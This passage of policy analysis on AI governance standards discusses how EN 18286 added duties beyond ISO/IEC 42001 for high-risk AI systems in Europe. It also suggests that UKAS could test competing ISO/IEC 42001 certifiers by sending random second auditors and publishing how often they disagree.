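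The European quality-management standard, EN 18286, is a partial counterexample to the argument that more standards dilute safety requirements. After the European Commission rejected the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 added duties for companies that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe and left the international standard unchanged. The counterexample is only partial because few buyers have the Commission's staff or its legal power to reject a standard.

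Competition between auditors may produce evidence sooner, because more certifiers will probably join BSI and ISOQAR in the British market for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. UKAS, which accredits them, could publish how many serious failings each certifier finds per audit. A fall in that number as more certifiers join would be a warning sign, although it might also mean that companies had become better at preparing. To distinguish between these explanations, UKAS could borrow from the Gujarat experiment by picking one certified company in 20 at random, sending a second auditor whom the company had not chosen, and publishing how often the two auditors disagreed.
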